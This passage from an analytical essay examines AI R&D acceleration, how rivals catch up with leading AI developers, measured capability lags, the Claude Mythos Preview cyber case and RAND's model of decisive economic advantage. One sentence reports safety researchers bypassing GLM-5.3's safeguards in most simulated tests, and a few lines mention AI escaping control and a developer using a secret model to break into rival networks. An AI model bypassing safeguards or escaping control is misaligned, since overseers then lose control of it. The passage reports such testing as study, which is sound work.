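METR then measured progress in the models themselves. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025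 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either would make the comparison between companies unreliable. If the difference is real, Anthropic has recently been accelerating more than the field as a whole, which is what the start of a widening gap would look like.

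The evidence that could help settle the dispute over chips is not public. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One published conclusion is that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident of this. This conclusion counts against the view that progress simply follows compute, although a laboratory can move chips from other uses to experiments.

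Doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more compute as well as better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
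2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required gain is larger still, perhaps 10 times.

The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* support her first step. Computing power has grown about 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency at least 3-fold, so software progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast to double the combined growth rate. If algorithms have been improving 6-fold a year, as some estimates suggest, software progress would only have to be 2.7 times as fast.

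Cotra's tenfold figure also fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own gain at about 12 times. But people judge such gains badly. In an early 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's estimate is far above Kwa's mainly because she asks what it would take to double progress in the models, after months of diminishing returns, while he asks how much more research people can do when AI writes their code.

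### The forecasts after METR's assessment

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They changed them sharply in November, five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They derived this from METR's two main figures, a doubling of the pace and an 80% share of that doubling due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. By the new estimate, the real world was five months ahead of their scenario AI 2027.

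All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs, even if those humans were the best in the world. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had been the soonest in the group, and even he had given only a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

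They used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives 2027, as does extending Anthropic's figures on automation. Employees' estimates of their productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, has a median of February 2027. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent because most use data from Anthropic. If the better measure is the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers, and AI is responsible for 80% of that too, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

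*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too limited to forecast automated research, and that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Policymakers rely almost entirely on information that companies choose to release.

### When automated research would leave the gap bounded

Weak returns to research would be enough by themselves to prevent a lasting lead. If r is well below 1, the first developer to automate its research gets a burst of progress that fades, and a follower with similar resources ends up almost level. METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns makes this less likely in the near future. Returns could still fall later, once AI has used up the easy improvements, but a leader might already have gained decisive power by then.

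A shortage of chips would limit the gap only if the leading developers had similar numbers of them. Suppose r is 1.2 and two developers automate on the same day with identical software, but one has twice as many chips. By the time its software has become 32 times as efficient, the other's has become only about 4.4 times as efficient. That is about a sevenfold advantage in software, compared with 2.1-fold for a four-month head start with equal chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the developer with more chips can run more of them, and the other cannot make up the difference with more labour. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has at least five times as much computing power as DeepSeek. A chip shortage could therefore slow everybody down and keep the American companies fairly close to one another, but still leave DeepSeek behind.

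The supply of chips is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. Under Greenblatt's rule, that growth makes research 1.6 times as fast even with no gain in labour. Any limit that chips place on the speed of research would therefore rise every year, and would rise fastest for the developer that bought the most chips.

The gap could also stay small if several developers automated their research at nearly the same time. Even with r at 2, if a follower with equal chips started one month after the leader instead of four, the leader would be only 1.6 times ahead after its fifth doubling. But two companies that seem level now because they release comparable models every few months might not be close enough once doublings take only weeks.

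Some evidence suggests that the leading American companies are advancing at a similar pace. OpenAI reported in September on its efforts to automate research. It has also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Anthropic's chief science officer later published that company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both companies' losses have fallen over time. But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two companies could have equal losses while one had an AI that was much better at research.

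A follower can learn some discoveries from others, contrary to the table's assumption that it makes them all itself. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its lead consists of facts that a rival could use as soon as it learned them.

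## How rivals catch up, and how far behind they are

Rivals can catch up with a leading AI developer by hiring its staff, training their own models on its products' answers, or stealing a finished model. Sometimes they can catch up without inside information, because the leader's success shows them which ideas are worth pursuing. How far behind they stay depends on how quickly these methods work compared with how quickly the leader advances.

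### How a lead leaks away

Anyone with enough chips can start using a published method immediately. When a developer publishes only part of a method, others have to reconstruct the rest. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Public information about it was limited, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

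Rivals can also rediscover an idea independently, knowing little more than that it works. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Once o1 existed, they knew the idea worked and could justify spending money on it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the history of language models as a series of cycles in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did.

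Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. The company would also have to run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

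When staff change employers, the new employer immediately gains unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. But people move in both directions between leaders and followers, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring may therefore help the leaders at least as much as the followers.

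Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A follower buys access to the leader's model, sends it a great many questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower can start as soon as the leader's product goes on sale. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well.

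Distilling a model doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The copy performs worse than the original, especially if it is small. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

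Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* plays down the importance of distillation, which means training on a rival model's answers. The article covers a model that Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) announced in August 2026. Z.ai attributes the improvement over its previous model to more computing power and a larger, more varied set of practice tasks. Collecting a rival's answers does not provide those tasks or the infrastructure to train on them. Some of the tasks may come from suppliers that American developers also use, though, because American data companies have reportedly begun selling to Chinese developers.

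An open-weight release gives rivals the whole model at once, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer cannot take the model back or stop users from removing its safeguards. Leading developers rarely release their best models this way, so open-weight releases mostly help companies and states that are behind the best open-weight developer.

Open-weight models can help rivals catch up only as long as some capable developer is willing to release them. Meta's founder argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Regulation does little to restrict open-weight releases for now. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly do not cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,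 it didn’t*. Hardware is more of an obstacle, since GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Theft could close a gap faster than any other channel. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single 2.8-terabyte hard drive. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within days, without any training. In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the leading American model. But the parameters do not include the code, data and experience used to produce them, so a thief catches up once and then starts to fall behind again. A successful theft would probably stay secret, so it is hard to say how much theft has helped rivals so far.

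As costs fall, rivals can match older capabilities even if nobody leaks anything. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. But cheaper computing also lets the leader run more copies of its newest model, so rivals that catch up to its older models don't necessarily narrow its lead.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months since January 2023.

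The "not significantly better" test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap is almost seven months of progress.

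The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to match scores first reached by closed models. They were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests. Part of the difference might be an artefact of the testing, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well.

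*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same pattern. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 90%. On a private test of translating programs from one language to another, they scored 42% and 80%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, which makes it six months behind.

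*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides the most direct measurements of the lag in cyber capability. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag in 2025 was 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier.

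Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between countries looks similar to the gap between open and closed models. Since 2023, Chinese models have been on average seven months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, which suggested that it had nearly caught up. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Moonshot's list left out cyber tests and serious mathematics, and estimates the lag on Epoch AI's index at 4.4 to 5.3 months. European companies were 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

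The leading American companies are closer together. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 and converts the gaps into months at 14 points a year.

| Company | Model | Score | Approximate months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
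| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |

The margins of error are several points wide and overlap, so the order of the American companies is uncertain.

The Chinese companies are surprisingly close given how few chips they have. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company with a tenth of the computing power and equally good algorithms should be a year behind. A lag of four to seven months would imply only a two- to fourfold shortage, so leaks and clever engineering may be making up for a factor of roughly three to five. This estimate is crude, but it fits Epoch AI's view that followers can narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

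### Do leaks speed up when research does?

If Kokotajlo was wrong to expect leaks to speed up less than research, lags measured in months should shrink as progress accelerates.

Reasoning models have raised the top score for general capability by 14 points a year, compared with the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind grew only from three months to four. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

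The best evidence against Kokotajlo's view comes from cyber capability. According to Lyptus Research's figures in The Decoder, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Over roughly the same time, AISI's estimate of the lag fell by about a third. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 and earlier, and it cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models can repeat the larger jumps closed models made in April.

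So far the evidence mostly supports Kokotajlo's view. Some ways of catching up get faster, since distillation can begin on release day and AI can help to reconstruct a method, but hiring people, building data centres and training large models still take months. Developers can avoid some of these delays, as Z.ai did when it announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2 by keeping the same base model and extending only the later stage of training. But if lags stay at four to seven months, faster progress will still widen the leader's advantage.

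### Models that companies keep to themselves

These measurements count from a model's release, and American companies often wait to release a finished model. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and this difference is probably the largest reason Chinese companies seem to keep up. If an American company releases a model three months after finishing it and a Chinese company releases one immediately, a measured lag of four months corresponds to an actual lag of about seven.

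Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. The public first got a model with a similar score fifteen weeks later, when Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Epoch AI could not include Mythos Preview in its index because there were too few public results, but scaling01 estimated, by converting Anthropic's own scores, that it would have got about 161. That would have moved Anthropic from third place in the table to first.

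Most published lags also look backwards, which would be a problem even if companies released everything immediately. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so they would hardly change if the leader made a big jump tomorrow. Dominance depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. In July, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and projected that they would match Mythos Preview's overall score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. The faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave about nine months. Both estimates are roughly twice the backward-looking lag.

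### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

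Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They received access to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

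Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was closer to four months. An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview had been about level with GPT-5.5.

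Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools seem to have already found most of its other flaws.

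In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download on 28 August, less than five months after the April announcement. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests.

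How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an attack, Z.ai reports a score of 54% for GLM-5.3, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, but it scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.ai did, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that places it level with the best of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is still good enough to do damage. Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

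Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was too narrow an advantage to be decisive. Breaking into many computers doesn't give a company an army, factories or territory, and victims can disconnect and repair their machines. The model was also unreliable even against a weakly defended network. It was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. *That Mythos moment*, a summary of the test by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the network was small and had no human defenders or systems for detecting intruders.

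Anthropic also reduced its own lead by using it to help partners fix flaws, because nobody could exploit a flaw once it was fixed. One of those partners was Google, a direct competitor. The American government could also intervene, and at one point it issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

All this is reassuring about one model held by one company, but less so about what another developer could do with a secret model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. A developer that wanted to attack could have used such a period to break into other laboratories or government networks and plant software there for later use. Six weeks was probably too short to win control of anything important with this model, but it might be long enough with a more capable one.

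### What would break catch-up

If a leader withheld its models for longer, followers could not learn from its products. They could not distil the models and might not know which abilities to try to reproduce. If the leader kept its models secret for four months and followers were four months behind its public models, the true lag would be eight months. If capability doubled every six weeks, the leader would then be about 40 times as capable as its followers, compared with about six times for a four-month lag.

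A company that withholds its best model can limit the lost revenue by selling a weaker one in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Interconnects observes that American companies have been able to afford long delays because demand for their existing models is so high.

If computing power became more concentrated, followers might learn a new method as soon as it leaked and still lack the chips to train with it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It also estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows only three- to fourfold. In a shortage, companies that already own chips or can outbid others will do best.

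Export controls add to the problem for Chinese companies, although they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

Tight security would make theft harder and slow the spread of ideas through staff. But the leader's researchers would waste time repeating work if they could not talk freely to one another, and rivals could still discover the same ideas independently. A government that wanted its country to stay ahead might help with security and pay to offset some of the wasted work. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

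Withholding models, tight security and a chip shortage would reinforce one another. The first two would leave followers with little except rediscovery and falling costs, and followers need chips to exploit either. A chip shortage also gives the leader a reason to withhold its models, because chips that serve customers are not available for research. Once AI does most of that research, a leader may gain more by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling access to it.

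## When a lead in AI becomes a lead in wealth

A leader that withholds its best model gives up the revenue from selling it, but still has to pay for chips, electricity and data centres, which mostly come from other companies. Its lead in AI can become a lead in wealth only if it can pay for these without handing its technology to rivals.

### Selling or hoarding

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a leading AI developer could live on investors' money for about five years while keeping its discoveries secret, if investors stayed as patient as they were then. AI companies often went years without making a profit, and DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

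Christiano replied that a hoarder would fall behind competitors that sold more and could buy more chips. AI projects could get by without selling anything in 2019 because they made little that anyone wanted to buy, but that would change once AI did a large share of the world's work. Christiano added that if the hoarder's technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that, because governments would tax or nationalise such a company and rivals would copy it.

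Kokotajlo did accept that hoarding gets more expensive as growth speeds up. If world output doubles every year, a secret project's fixed annual budget falls to an eighth of its original share of world output within three years. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the share would fall by only about 8% over the same period. Patient investors therefore make hoarding plausible today, but less so in the fast-growing world Kokotajlo was writing about. However, an investor who gets richer with the boom, such as a parent company that also rents out computing power, could keep raising the budget.

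Events in 2026 support Christiano. In June, the American government was restricting who could use the newest models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), wrote that AI companies have to recover their costs in the few months between a model's release and the arrival of competitors. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 government-approved companies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. But the government imposed these delays, and investors might be more forgiving of a company that withheld a model because it expected to win the whole market.

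Developing AI also costs much more than it did in 2019, and a company that stopped selling its AI would have to compete for chips with companies that still had paying customers. It would have many such competitors, since the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

A leader can also sell some things and keep others to itself. Wei Dai, who took part in the 2019 discussion, noted that Google sells the use of its search technology without revealing how it works. AI companies do the same when they sell access to a model, although customers can then distil it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that laboratories may do better to keep their best models to themselves and sell the products they build with them.

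By 2025, Kokotajlo had in mind a version of this in which the leading company sells drugs, films, games and software, and spends the proceeds on raw materials and labour. It uses these to build highly automated factories with industrial technology that it doesn't share. Once the factories can quickly build more factories, the company no longer needs customers. This answers much of Christiano's objection, because the company trades for everything it needs and withholds only what would let others compete.

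Kokotajlo's idea of a secret government project funded by taxes avoids the problem of a fixed budget, because tax revenue grows with the economy. A tax equal to 2% of American output would raise about $600 billion a year, about four-fifths of what the largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. A project of that size would be hard to hide, but rivals could know it existed without learning its methods.

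### RAND's model of a widening gap

Even a leader that sells freely might get richer faster than its customers do. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), models when this would happen. The title refers to a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer recover, whatever policies it tries.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

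- Q, the gap in technology, meaning how good each bloc's AI is
- D, the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI
- H, the gap in hardware, meaning chips, data centres and power

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 1.4 means about four times as much.

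The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three. After that fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in Q = a × Q + β × D

change in D = b × D + ρ × Q − τ × (D − H)

change in H = c × H + μ × Y

The letters a, b and c are self-feedback terms. When they are negative, gaps shrink on their own as the follower copies the leader. For example, if a is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves in about five years. If a is positive, the technology gap grows on its own, as in an intelligence explosion.

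The other terms connect the gaps. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improving the AI increases its use. The τ term applies only when D is larger than H, and it holds deployment back because there isn't enough hardware to run it. Y is the income gap, and μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. If capital costs the same in both blocs and investment responds quickly, Y equals Q + D.

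### When the gaps close

If there is plenty of hardware, the gaps close when two conditions hold:

a + b < 0

a × b > β × ρ

Suppose a and b are both negative and the leader is ahead in deployment. Using AI more widely improves the leader's technology until copying cancels out the improvement. The better technology then supports more deployment, until copying cancels that out too. The deployment lead shrinks if β × ρ is smaller than a × b and grows if β × ρ is larger. Sytsma calls this feedback loop a development flywheel, and it can make a lead grow even while the follower copies both the technology and its uses.

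When hardware is scarce, a bloc can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. H then replaces D in the equation for technology and in the income gap. With fast investment, the conditions become:

a + c + μ < 0

a × (c + μ) > β × μ

(Deployment also has to respond more strongly to the hardware limit than to its own momentum, as it always does in Sytsma's simulations.) The leader can now widen its lead only by turning income into hardware, which is slower. But if μ is large enough, the shortage protects the leader, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

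Sytsma chose parameters to illustrate several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and advantages fade quickly. In the "development flywheel", copying is also fast, but using AI improves it very strongly. The "stable gap" lies between them. The table applies the conditions to his numbers, and its doubling and halving times are for the logarithmic gaps.

| Scenario | Ample hardware: a × b against β × ρ | Result | Scarce hardware: a × (c + μ) against β × μ | Result |
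| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005 | Halves in 4 years | 0.06 > 0.0005 | Halves in 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08 | Doubles in 5 years | 0.015 > 0.010 | Halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81 | Doubles in 1 year | 0.02 < 0.09 | Doubles in 4.5 years |

Only the hardware limit stops the stable gap from continuing to widen. Under that limit, the gap closes so slowly that the leader keeps a large part of its advantage for decades. In the flywheel scenario, the limit slows the leader a great deal but doesn't stop it.

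In the stable gap scenario, whether the gap widens depends on how much the leader reinvests. The scenario has a μ of 0.05, which on Sytsma's scale means putting roughly an extra 5% of output a year into AI infrastructure. If μ rose above about 0.064, the gap would start to widen even with scarce hardware. Kedrosky estimated in July 2025 that AI investment was 1.2% of American output, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. At that rate, the gap would close. A government that treated AI as a wartime priority could push spending past the 0.064 threshold.

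### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations and drew most of the values at random from wide ranges. Some ranges come from historical data, such as how quickly smartphones spread. There is no precedent for β and ρ, so he let each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow.

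He counted how often the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. If their incomes start equal, the ratio between them must grow by about 26% a year to reach 100 in 20 years.

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
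| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Overall, about half of the runs reached a 100-fold gap. In about a fifth, the blocs converged. The rest diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, and mainly widened the gap in those that diverged.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two by the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an explosion, although some runs took only three. The median without one was about 14.5 years.

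The headline figure of one half mostly reflects Sytsma's assumptions about whether a technology gap reinforces itself. He drew values of a between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive value, which means an intelligence explosion was built in from the start. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others.

The top of that range is also partly a guess. Sytsma supposed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after the follower has copied what it can. No data supports the last figure, but it largely determines how fast the leader can widen its lead.

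The simulations without an explosion are more informative. With Sytsma's ranges, the flywheel would widen the gap in about 86% of them if hardware were never scarce. Yet it almost never produced a 100-fold gap by itself, because deployment soon required more hardware than was available. After that, the leader depended on reinvestment, which was usually too weak. If AI doesn't greatly speed up its own development, physical limits do a lot to contain the gap.

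### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through measures such as procurement rules and technical standards. Each policy had a weak version and a strong version that was three times as forceful.

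| Policy, starting at a fivefold income gap | 100-fold gaps avoided, with an explosion | 100-fold gaps avoided, without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When there was an explosion, earlier action worked better. If the follower applied strong denial while the income gap was still small, it avoided about 25% of the 100-fold gaps, twice as many as when it waited until the gap was fivefold. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well late as early, but weaker denial was somewhat less effective when delayed. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, though his table shows that force also matters a good deal, at least when there is no explosion.

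The policies he tested do poorly against an explosion largely because their effects are small. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06, so if a was 0.3 before, it is still 0.24 afterwards, and the leader keeps pulling away. A policy that stopped the leader's research altogether would do better, but a follower would have few peaceful ways to impose one.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. It would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, such as a key part of the chip supply chain. The United States is currently both the leader and the country that restricts chip exports. China can try to build its own supply chain, but it can't cut American companies off from the most advanced chips.

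### How far to trust the model

The equations put no limit on how large the leader's technological advantage can grow. If a is 0.5, a six-month head start of average size gives the leader an advantage after 20 years that would take more than 1,800 digits to write out. Such an advantage is impossible, so the simulations are a better guide to whether a gap starts to widen than to how large it becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

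He also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. In an appendix, he shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible without this assumption, although a given lead in deployment matters less while people still do much of the work. His model leaves out alliances, other countries, trade in goods and the risk that AI systems escape control. An alliance of followers would start with more resources, and a leading government that lost control of its AI could end up with nothing.

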